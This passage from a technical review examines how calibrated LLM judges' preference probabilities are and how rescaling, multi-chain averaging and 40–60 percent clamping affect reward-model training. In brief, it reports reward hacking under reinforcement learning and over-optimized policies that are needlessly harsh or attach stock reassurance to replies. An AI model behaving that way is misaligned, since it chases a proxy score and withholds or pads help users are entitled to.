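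| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Instruction tuning raised the average expected calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format raised it further to 0.22. Accuracy also improved, by about four percentage points from tuning and one from the format. In each family the larger model lost less calibration, but the differences between families were as large as those between model sizes.

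The same study found that models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears to be their own. When asked whether an answer was correct, they gave "true" an average probability 16 percentage points higher if the answer was in the assistant's turn than if it was in the user's. This could inflate a judge's confidence if a developer asks for it after the judge has given its verdict.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares a pretrained Mistral model with two fine-tuned versions. The version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version that also went through DPO was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true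 ones, and DPO does not. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that supervised tuning can also significantly harm calibration. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct token slightly below 1, reduced calibration error in all of that paper's tests with little loss of accuracy.

### Recent measurements of AI judges

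Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on judging itself rather than on exam questions. They used JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is correct and the other contains a subtle error, and had each model state a confidence along with its verdict. Qwen3-235B did best, with 77% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12. Claude Sonnet 4 had 64% accuracy and an ECE of 0.18, and GPT-4o had 50% accuracy and an ECE of 0.39. GPT-4o's ECE was even higher when its confidence was measured from token probabilities (0.45) or from the split of ten repeated verdicts (0.47).

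More accurate judges generally had lower calibration errors, partly because of how expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated. A judge that gives 90% confidence on every pair has an ECE of 0.9 minus its accuracy, so its ECE rises when a harder test lowers its accuracy. The scoring may also exaggerate calibration error for weak models. Mistral-Nemo was correct on only 20% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the test counted inconsistent or unusable verdicts as wrong.

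In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared two sources of probabilities on 490 pairs of chatbot responses: the normalized token probability, as in Constitutional AI, and a number the judge wrote when asked how likely response A was to be better.

| Range | Token probability: stated | Token probability: A better | Written number: stated | Written number: A better |
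|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Most token probabilities fell in the first and last rows, so the rows between them probably contain few pairs. In the last row, the average label of 0.98 would train a reward model toward a margin of 3.89, while the observed rate of 0.61 corresponds to a margin of 0.45. The written numbers were much closer to the observed rates, with an average gap of 0.12 per row, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities.

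Written numbers aren't reliably better, though. Li and colleagues found them only slightly better with two open models. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned models in the chat format had an ECE of 0.41 to 0.71 when they wrote a percentage for each exam answer, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 when their confidence was taken from the probabilities of the answer letters. Three in four of those answers were wrong, so errors this large imply that the models were highly confident in many wrong answers. A developer would have to test both methods on the kind of pairs that need labels.

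### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, T:

1. Collect some pairs with trusted labels and keep them out of the reward model's training data.
2. Convert the feedback model's probability for each pair to log-odds, z.
3. Find the T that minimizes the cross-entropy between σ(z/T) and the trusted labels.
4. Replace every label in the training data with σ(z/T).

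A temperature above 1 pulls labels toward 0.5. At T = 2.5, a label of 0.98 becomes 0.83 and a label of 0.67 becomes 0.57. Temperature scaling never changes which response is favored, so it has no effect on thresholded labels.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of T = 2.5 largely fixed their assistant's calibration on three evaluations, but they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature can undo. Liu and colleagues divided reward margins by 20/3, which is the same operation with a much higher temperature. They chose that value to resemble other data sets rather than to fit trusted labels.

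Temperature scaling divides every target margin for the reward model by T. If one set of scores can reproduce all the labels, this shrinks the scores without changing the ranking of responses. A developer could then get the same policy by leaving the labels alone and multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by T. When labels conflict with each other, as real ones do, temperature scaling can also change the ranking, because a few extreme labels no longer dominate the fit.

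Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces each label with σ(az + b). Here a has the same effect as 1/T, and b shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, which can offset a constant position bias. In the earlier example, response A got 0.67 in the first slot and 0.57 in the second, or log-odds of 0.70 and 0.28. If the first slot adds 0.21 and the second subtracts 0.21, removing the shift gives 0.49 both times, which is a label of 0.62. A developer who already averages over both orders has little need for b. Swapping the names of the two responses should turn a label of p into 1 − p, which holds for every pair only if b is 0.

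Li and colleagues' tests suggest that correcting the slope matters more than correcting the shift. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Gemma-2-9B from 0.129 to 0.083 and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.210 to 0.153. Contextual calibration, which measures a judge's bias on a prompt with no real content and subtracts it, raised Gemma's ECE to 0.160 and lowered Qwen's only to 0.189.

With enough trusted labels, even a weak judge can be useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that combining a full panel of judges and calibrating the result can work better than keeping only the most accurate judges. A judge with a consistent bias is still informative because calibration can correct or even reverse its votes.

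### Training a judge to match people's preferences

Rescaling applies the same curve to every pair. Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned judges to write better probabilities. They needed many annotations per pair to estimate the split in a population, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of people. The model took on a randomly chosen persona for each annotation, such as a technical specialist, a safety advocate or an everyday user, so the judges learned to match a simulated population.

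The researchers used 50,000 annotations for each of two training methods. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten annotations on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to output the share of annotations that favored response B. For reinforcement learning, they collected one annotation on each of 50,000 pairs. The judge output a probability p that B was better and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y was 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise.

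The second method needs only one annotation per comparison because the average reward is highest when the judge outputs the true share of annotators who prefer a response. If 70% of annotators prefer B, a judge that outputs 0.7 for B gets an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for an output of 0.5 and 0.70 for an output of 1.

The test used 1,000 other pairs with ten annotations each. Squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's probability for a response and the share of annotators who preferred it. Agreement is how often the judge picked the majority's choice.

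| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

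Reinforcement learning gave the best results on every measure except Gemma's ECE, where temperature scaling was slightly better. That exception means little, because Li and colleagues computed ECE against majority votes. A judge that reported every share perfectly would look underconfident by this measure, so squared error is the better measure. On squared error, temperature scaling still achieved most of the improvement for Gemma by fitting a single number. Fine-tuning helped more by making the judges pick the majority's choice more often, which rescaling can't do.

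The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning probably came from using ten times as many pairs. Training with reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten annotations each gave worse results than training on 50,000 pairs with one each. A developer with a fixed budget would probably do better to label more pairs once than fewer pairs repeatedly.

The best judge was still far from accurate. Its squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.28. Some of this error arises because the target is a share estimated from only ten annotations, but that noise can account for at most 0.025 of the squared error. The remainder still implies a typical miss of more than 0.2.

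Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three people. The Gemma judge trained with reinforcement learning agreed with the human majority on 73% of them, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This suggests that training on simulated annotators carried over to real people's choices, but three labels per pair are too few to check the probabilities closely.

### Errors that average calibration hides

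A reward model can learn the wrong preferences from the labels of a perfectly calibrated judge. Suppose a judge gives response A a label of 0.70 in 200 pairs. People prefer A 60% of the time in the 100 pairs where it is the longer response, and 80% of the time in the 100 where it is the shorter one. Overall, people prefer A 70% of the time, so the reliability plot shows no error, even though the label is 10 points too high when A is longer and 10 points too low when A is shorter.

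The correct margins are 0.41 when A is longer and 1.39 when it is shorter. The judge's labels give a margin of 0.85 in both cases, so a reward model trained on them doesn't learn that people dislike the extra length. Temperature or Platt scaling can't fix this, because the labels in the two groups are identical.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, analyze this problem for a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response. Let q be the judge's probability for a pair, p* the share of people who prefer A, and X the difference between the two responses' features. The harmful part of the judge's error is

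b = E[(q − p*) X]

where E is the average over the training pairs. Calibration requires q − p* to average zero among all pairs with the same label. It does not require b to be zero. In the example, let X be +1 when A is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The judge's error is +0.10 in the first case and −0.10 in the second, so b = 0.10. The fitted weights move away from the correct ones in proportion to b, and for small errors the resulting loss in the policy grows with the square of b. Random errors that have nothing to do with the features average out and leave b near zero.

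The choice of training pairs can also unbalance biases that previously canceled out. Suppose a judge overrates longer responses by 0.10 on chat prompts and underrates them by 0.10 on coding prompts. With equal numbers of each, b is zero. If a developer selects 80% coding prompts, b becomes 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.06, although the judge hasn't changed. Any filter that favors some kinds of pairs could have this effect, including the common one that keeps only pairs with a large gap in scores.

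Correcting these errors requires human labels and some idea of which features to check. A developer could draw separate reliability plots for pairs where the favored response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) include such features in the recalibration. Their model estimates how much each feature shifts the LLM's judgments away from human ones and tests whether the shift is statistically significant.

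Du and colleagues fit human and judge labels together. In their model, the judge's log-odds are the human reward margin plus a separate term for the judge's bias, and they choose the pairs that best distinguish the two. They tested this on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with soft labels from 17 judges. Their method reduced the estimated loss in policy quality by 29% compared with a rule that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. Accuracy in predicting human choices rose only slightly, from 58.21% to 58.27%. The researchers estimated the policy loss using a reward fitted to other human votes, and did not train a language model on the result.

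## Why does reasoning before the verdict push labels towards 0 and 1?

A judge that reasons first usually names the winner in its reasoning, so it then gives the matching verdict a high probability. That probability depends on the reasoning the judge happened to write, so it doesn't measure how often the judge would reach the same verdict if it reasoned again.

### What the answer probability measures

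Bai and colleagues started the judge's reply with "Let's think step-by-step" and let it reason before giving its verdict. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, typically stated which option was better, so the labels were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Lee and colleagues collected a chain of thought in two steps. They first asked the judge to explain which summary was better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then appended the explanation to the prompt, asked for the preferred summary, and looked up the probabilities of "1" and "2" as usual.

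Write c for one chain, P(c) for the probability that the judge writes it, and P(A | c) for the probability of answering A after it. The judge's overall probability for A is an average over every chain it might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(c) × P(A | c)

A developer who reads the answer tokens after one chain c gets P(A | c), the probability that the judge prefers A given that chain. Suppose 70% of the judge's chains conclude that A is better and give A a probability of 0.99, while the other 30% favor B and give A 0.01. Averaged over all chains, the probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.8. Each chain alone gives a margin of 4.6 in favor of either A or B.

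An extreme label such as 0.99 can be accurate. Careful reasoning about which of two proofs is valid, for example, might find the error every time. But if the chains split 70 to 30 on a question with one right answer, at most 70% of them can be correct, although the model gives each verdict a probability of 0.99. Disagreement between chains is therefore evidence of overconfidence, even when the developer doesn't know the right answer.

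*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how extreme these probabilities can get. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, wrote its reasoning and then chose one of four verdicts on a factual claim. Over 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. Used as a preference label, even that minimum would train a reward model toward a margin of 10.8.

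The verdicts were much less repeatable than those probabilities suggest. Xu also ran the model through a different hosting service with the same prompts and cases, and the two runs agreed on only 217 of the 279 verdicts (78%). If 0.99998 were the chance of getting the same verdict again, the runs would have agreed on almost all of them. Small numerical differences between servers can change a word early in the reasoning and lead to a different conclusion, though the two services may have differed in other ways too.

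Doubts can also appear in a judge's reasoning without affecting its verdict. In another of Xu's tests, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side 27 times on claims where the correct verdict was that the evidence conflicts. In 18 of those cases, it had listed evidence against the side it picked.

### Separating reasoning from reinforcement learning

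Constitutional AI can't show how much of the overconfidence came from reasoning, because Bai and colleagues changed the feedback model at the same time. Their ordinary soft labels came from a pretrained model. For labels with reasoning, they switched to an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically wrote better chains of thought, and they rewrote the prompt as a conversation. Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a similar assistant's answer probabilities too extreme even without reasoning. Bai and colleagues plausibly attribute the overconfidence to the chains of thought, but they don't report the same assistant's labels without them.

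*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) gave exam questions in 57 subjects to seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. It asked each model once for a direct answer and once for at least three steps of reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen answer in all seven models, and raised it more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose in five models. It fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, probably because their accuracy improved more than their confidence.

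To separate the change in confidence from the change in answers, Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is the same in both conditions, so any change in calibration must come from the probabilities. The ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

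Their explanation is that a language model predicts each token from the text before it, so a convincing argument for an option makes that option more likely. The argument may not need to be good. In one example, the model's reasoning was muddled and did not really support its final answer, yet its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning. In another, the model gave a wrong answer a probability of 94% after coherent but mistaken reasoning, compared with more than 99% for its answer after correct reasoning.

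That second example suggests that the probabilities can still contain some useful information when they fall in a narrow range. In log-odds, 0.94 is 2.8 and 0.99 is 4.6, so temperature scaling could widen the gap between the two probabilities enough to be useful. It would help much less if nearly all the probabilities were above 0.999, as in Xu's test.

### Averaging over several chains

A developer can estimate the judge's overall probability by sampling several chains and averaging the labels. When each chain gives a label near 0 or 1, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is about √(p(1−p)/n) for n chains. With p = 0.7:

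| Chains | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.11 |
| 84 | 0.05 |

Five chains give a rough label, because all five would favor A in about 17% of cases, giving a label close to 1, and most would favor B in another 16%.

More chains can be expensive. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label with one short chain in each order of the responses would cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. Sixteen chains in each order would cost about $0.91 if the developer paid for the full prompt each time.

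Training a reward model doesn't always require a precise label for each pair. One randomly sampled chain per pair behaves like a sampled hard label, so over many similar pairs the labels keep the judge's 70 to 30 split.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, behaves more like thresholding. The judge writes the same chain every time, so the 30% of chains that favor B never appear in the data. Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding by default, so their labels with reasoning probably lost much of the judge's uncertainty, apart from what appeared when the two orders gave different verdicts.

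Greedy decoding can even choose the judge's less common verdict. Suppose 40% of a judge's chains start with the level of detail and end with A, 35% start with accuracy and end with B, and 25% start with tone and also end with B. B wins in 60% of the chains, but greedy decoding starts with detail and picks A every time.

Some newer judges can't use greedy decoding. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, reports that models that always reason first need random sampling to produce valid output. It used a sampling temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models, which makes likely tokens more likely than at the normal setting of 1. Labels from such a judge probably fall between sampled and thresholded labels.

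Two early tests of averaging gave opposite results. Bai and colleagues sampled five chains for each of their 438 test comparisons and averaged the answer probabilities. They report a small improvement in accuracy over a single chain, without a figure. Lee and colleagues averaged sixteen chains on summaries, and agreement with people fell at every sampling temperature they tried:

| Chains | Sampling temperature | Agreement with people |
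|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (greedy) | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Averaging probably didn't cause the fall. Results with four chains were within 0.4 percentage points of those with sixteen, and any harm from averaging should have grown with the number of chains. Lee and colleagues suggest that random sampling produces worse reasoning than greedy decoding, which fits the steady decline as the temperature rises. They didn't report results for a single sampled chain at the same temperatures, so averaging could still have improved on those. If the single chains in Bai and colleagues' test were also sampled, the small gain they found fits this explanation.

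Both tests counted only how often the judge picked the right winner, so neither measured calibration. With sixteen chains, the judge could have picked the right winner slightly less often than with one greedy chain and still given much better-calibrated probabilities.

### Better winners, worse probabilities

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) provide the best evidence on how reasoning changes a judge's probabilities, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges, with and without a brief explanation before the judgement. The judges either scored each response from 1 to 9 or chose the better of two. The responses came from RewardBench and MT-Bench. MT-Bench contains chatbot responses, with several human judgements for many of its pairs.

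Reasoning narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1 8B's possible judgements in every case reported. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. For a two-way choice, a standard deviation of 0.065 corresponds to a probability of 0.996 for the favoured response, so GPT-4o's judgements were already close to certain without reasoning. Llama's average fell from 0.318 to 0.215, which corresponds to a rise in that probability from about 0.89 to 0.95.

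Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of reading the judgement. The mode is the most likely verdict or score, and the mean is the average of the options weighted by their probabilities, much like a soft label. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

When judges scored responses separately, most of that advantage came from ties. Without reasoning, the mode gave both responses the same score in 17% of GPT-4o's RewardBench pairs. The mean picked the right winner in 72% of those ties. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. The advantage shows that the probabilities contain slight preferences, but it isn't evidence that they are well calibrated.

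Reasoning often removed those slight preferences. Judges that gave scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons when the mean was used. For separately scored responses on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode, so a developer who looks only at the top score would barely notice that reasoning had reduced accuracy.

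When judges chose between two responses, reasoning usually made them more accurate. It helped all three smaller models on both benchmarks, and the only exception was GPT-4o on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models find it difficult to compare two responses, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread in their judgments. The table shows the results for two of the judges, using the mean. Lower squared error is better.

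| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Squared error with reasoning | Squared error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.6% | 90.5% | 0.094 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 87.3% | 85.9% | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 74.2% | 68.6% | 0.187 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.126 | 0.135 |

On MT-Bench, reasoning made GPT-4o better at choosing the winner but made its probabilities worse. Accuracy covers only the pairs on which people were unanimous, while squared error covers all 1,814 pairs and compares the label with the average human judgement. A developer who planned to threshold GPT-4o's labels would probably have preferred the version with reasoning, but one who planned to keep them soft would not. Reasoning improved both measures for Llama, because Llama so often chose the wrong winner without it.

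Reasoning also made position bias more extreme. On RewardBench, swapping the two responses changed GPT-4o's probability by an average of 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without. The average squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. With reasoning, the two averages are almost equal, which happens when nearly every change is either 0 or 1. So in about 8% of pairs, GPT-4o seems to have switched from being nearly certain that one response was better to being nearly certain that the other was. Averaging the two orders then loses any slight preference, as it does with hard verdicts.

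Even without reasoning, the judges' uncertainty was only loosely related to human disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of GPT-4o's judgements with that of human judgements on MT-Bench pairs. The rank correlation was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Llama chose between two responses, its correlation was close to zero with or without reasoning. A wider spread therefore does not always reflect how people would split.

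These results come from one greedy chain per judgement and one explanation prompt for each task. Wang and colleagues didn't average over chains, which might have restored some of the lost spread.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion about reasoning in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested three small Qwen 3 models, whose trained thinking mode can be switched on and off, on pairs from RewardBench. Thinking raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 60% to 79% on difficult chat questions and from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems. Thinking took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as judging directly.

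Thinking helped least on safety, the kind of comparison for which Constitutional AI used its feedback model. The two smaller models hardly improved there, and the largest went from 84% to 88%. With a written rubric and no thinking, the largest model reached 95%. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on applying specific rules, and that a checklist helps with this more than open-ended reasoning does.

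The thinking judges also changed their verdicts less often when Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, padded the worse one, or added irrelevant claims, such as that 90% of people preferred one of the assistants. The 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. For order swaps alone, the figures were 91% and 83%.

These findings conflict less with Wang and colleagues' results than they seem to. Both studies found that small models are better at choosing between two responses when they reason first. Jayarao and colleagues measured verdicts rather than probabilities, so their judges could have become both more accurate and more overconfident. Their judges also used longer reasoning, which they had learned in training, while Wang and colleagues asked for a short explanation.

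The benefit of an explanation may shrink as judges improve. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

### Judges that hide their token probabilities

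Many commercial judges don't give developers probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models provided none, and OpenAI's reasoning models didn't provide them when reasoning was on. The OpenAI models also didn't let developers set the sampling temperature, so developers couldn't control how much the reasoning chains varied.

Services that do return probabilities may list only the most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates a judge's confidence by adding the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict, and notes that one commercial service returns only the top twenty. After a long chain of reasoning, the losing verdict may not be on the list. In Xu's test, the judge wrongly picked a side on 57 claims with conflicting evidence, and the correct verdict was missing from the top twenty every time. With only the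 winning verdict's probability available, the developer has little choice but to record a 1.

Even when verdict probabilities are available, they can be nearly useless if the model reasons first. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check summaries and factual claims against source documents, writing an analysis before each verdict. On three public data sets, more than 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. The researchers tested whether these probabilities separated right from wrong verdicts using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.37 on summaries and 0.52 and 0.51 on the two sets of claims. It was higher on the researchers' own company data, ranging from 0.60 to 0.995, so the tiny differences near 1 are sometimes informative.

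The alternative that takes the least compute is to ask the judge to state its confidence. Qi and colleagues tried this on four kinds of check from their company data. Stated confidence had lower AUROCs than token probabilities on three of them (0.61 to 0.85, against 0.72 to 0.91) and a higher AUROC on the fourth (0.74 against 0.60). If the judge states its confidence after reasoning, a different chain of reasoning might have produced a different number. A high AUROC also doesn't mean the numbers are calibrated, so a developer would still need trusted labels to rescale them.

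Repeated sampling works with any judge whose answers vary. In Qi and colleagues' tests on samples of 500 items, a method that used agreement between five chains had an AUROC of 0.65 on summaries and 0.58 on one of the claim sets. That is better than the single-chain probabilities, but it takes five times as many queries. It also can't detect an error that every chain shares, such as a preference for longer responses. This may partly explain why repeating GPT-4o's verdict ten times gave worse calibration than its stated confidence in Tian and colleagues' tests.

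Qi and colleagues' own method, VERDI, estimates confidence from the text of a single chain. It measures the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict, how evenly the individual findings are split, and whether quotations appear in the source. A small statistical model, fitted to verdicts already marked right or wrong, combines these measures and a few simpler features, such as the number of hedging words, into a probability. On the same 500-item samples, VERDI scored 0.67 on summaries, slightly better than five chains, and 0.74 on claims, much better than five chains.

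VERDI works best when a judge checks facts against a document. On a check for overpromising, which depends more on tone, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Preference labels often depend on tone and style too, so the method would probably work better for judging which response is more factually accurate than for judging which is friendlier or less preachy.

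## What does clamping labels to between 40 and 60 percent do?

Clamping moves any label outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range, so a 40–60 percent clamp turns 0.99 into 0.6 and 0.03 into 0.4. Anthropic applied it to the near-certain labels that the judge produces after reasoning, and reported better behavior but gave no measurements. The clamp keeps the judge's choice of winner and shrinks the margin that the reward model should learn, but it is less clear why this would improve a policy.

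### What Anthropic reported

Bai and colleagues clamped only the labels that followed a chain of thought. Clamping let them avoid sampling several chains for each pair, which they would have needed to do to get real soft labels from a reasoning judge. They found that clamping to 20–80 percent slightly improved results and clamping to 40–60 percent improved them further, so they used 40–60 for their main results. Without clamping, the policies learned to give "more extreme responses".

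The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the evidence is the researchers' impression of three settings. It lists clamping among changes that seemed, qualitatively, to make responses better and more diverse. It doesn't define "extreme", show responses from an unclamped run, or mention a range narrower than 40–60 percent.

The same part of the paper reports that policies trained for too long with reinforcement learning could be too harsh in response to harmful prompts, or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea, explained why it was harmful, and then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimizing the reward model's score. They don't report which kind of label these policies were trained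 on, so the examples aren't evidence of what unclamped labels do.

### Smaller targets and weaker updates

When the reward model gives both responses the same score, it gives each a 0.5 probability of being better. The first update on such a pair is proportional to the label minus 0.5. The best margin between the two scores is the log-odds of the label.

| Label for the winner | Best margin | First push on an undecided pair |
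|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard) | none | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 (20–80 clamp) | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 (40–60 clamp) | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Clamping labels to between 40 and 60 percent changes a label of 0.99 to 0.6. This makes the margin that minimizes the loss about eleven times smaller and the first update about five times smaller. It can also reverse the direction of later updates. If the reward model already has a margin of 2, the clamped label narrows it, whereas the original label would still widen it slightly.

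Clamping leaves labels between 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged, raises lower labels to 0.4 and reduces higher ones to 0.6. When the judge reasons before answering, nearly all its labels are close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the clamped labels are 0.4 or 0.6. These two values carry the same information as hard labels. Clamping can't recover the uncertainty that was lost when the judge committed to one chain of thought. The winning response gets 0.6 even if the judge would reverse its verdict on the next chain, and a polite refusal gets the same 0.6 when the alternative is instructions for making a bomb.

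The clamp limits the target for each labeled pair, but it doesn't limit the reward model's scores, because score margins add up across pairs. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with labels of 0.6, the best fit is a margin of about 0.27 for A over B and for B over C. The margin for A over C is then 0.54, which is larger than the 0.41 that a label of 0.6 implies. During reinforcement learning, the policy can also write responses that score higher than anything in the training data, so reward hacking is still possible.

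### Clamping as strong label smoothing

For labels of 0 and 1, clamping is the same as label smoothing, which replaces 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε. The 40–60 clamp corresponds to ε = 0.4. On average, this gives the reward model the same target as hard labels with a random 40% flipped.

*GRAM* (2025), which trains a reward model to read two responses and pick one, shows that the smoothed loss can be rewritten as

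L(d) = −ln σ(d) + εd

The rewriting works because ln(1 − σ(d)) equals ln σ(d) − d. The −ln σ(d) term is the usual loss for a hard label, and εd is a penalty that grows with the margin d. With ε = 0.4 and a margin of 0, the hard-label loss pushes the margin up with a force of 0.5 and the penalty pushes it down with a force of 0.4, for a net upward force of 0.1. The two forces balance at a margin of 0.41.

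Smoothing is usually much weaker than this. *GRAM* sets ε to 0.1, which makes the winner's label 0.9 and the best margin 2.20. *GRAM* calls smoothing critical to its full method, but adding it to a plain version of the reward model made little difference. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.0% to 80.7%, while accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness fell from 80.3% to 79.5%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, both accuracies rose by less than one percentage point.

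The closest measurements for stronger smoothing come from experiments in which researchers flipped labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a random 30% of the labels in four public preference data sets, which gives the same average target as a label of 0.7. They trained reward models from four base models on each data set. The reward models' probabilities moved toward 0.5, and on one data set the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 to 0.086. In most cases, the reward models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The worst case, Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's human comparisons, kept 79%. If its best accuracy was 70%, it would have dropped to 55%, barely better than guessing.

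Shen and colleagues conclude that flipped labels mostly make a reward model less certain and only occasionally make it prefer the wrong response. Clamping should reduce accuracy less than flipping does, because it adds no random noise for the reward model to fit. It weakens every label by the same amount and never changes which response the label favors.

### Protection against wrong labels

Bai and colleagues don't test why clamping helped, so the explanations that follow are inferences. One is that clamping limits the damage when the judge prefers the wrong response.

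Wrong labels can harm a policy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one reward model on clean preferences and another on preferences with 30% of the labels flipped, then trained a policy with each. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policy trained with the first reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, and the other had 48.7%. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reinforcement learning amplifies a reward model's errors through reward hacking.

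If the judge picks the wrong response with a label of 0.99, the reward model's target is a margin of 4.60 in the wrong direction. Clamping reduces that to 0.41, but it weakens correct labels just as much. Suppose the judge labels 100 similar pairs with this confidence and is right in 80. If the reward model can't tell the pairs apart, it learns from their average label. Clamping lowers the average label for the better response from 0.79 to 0.56, and the margin from 1.35 to 0.24. The better response still scores higher, so clamping has only changed the scale of the margin.

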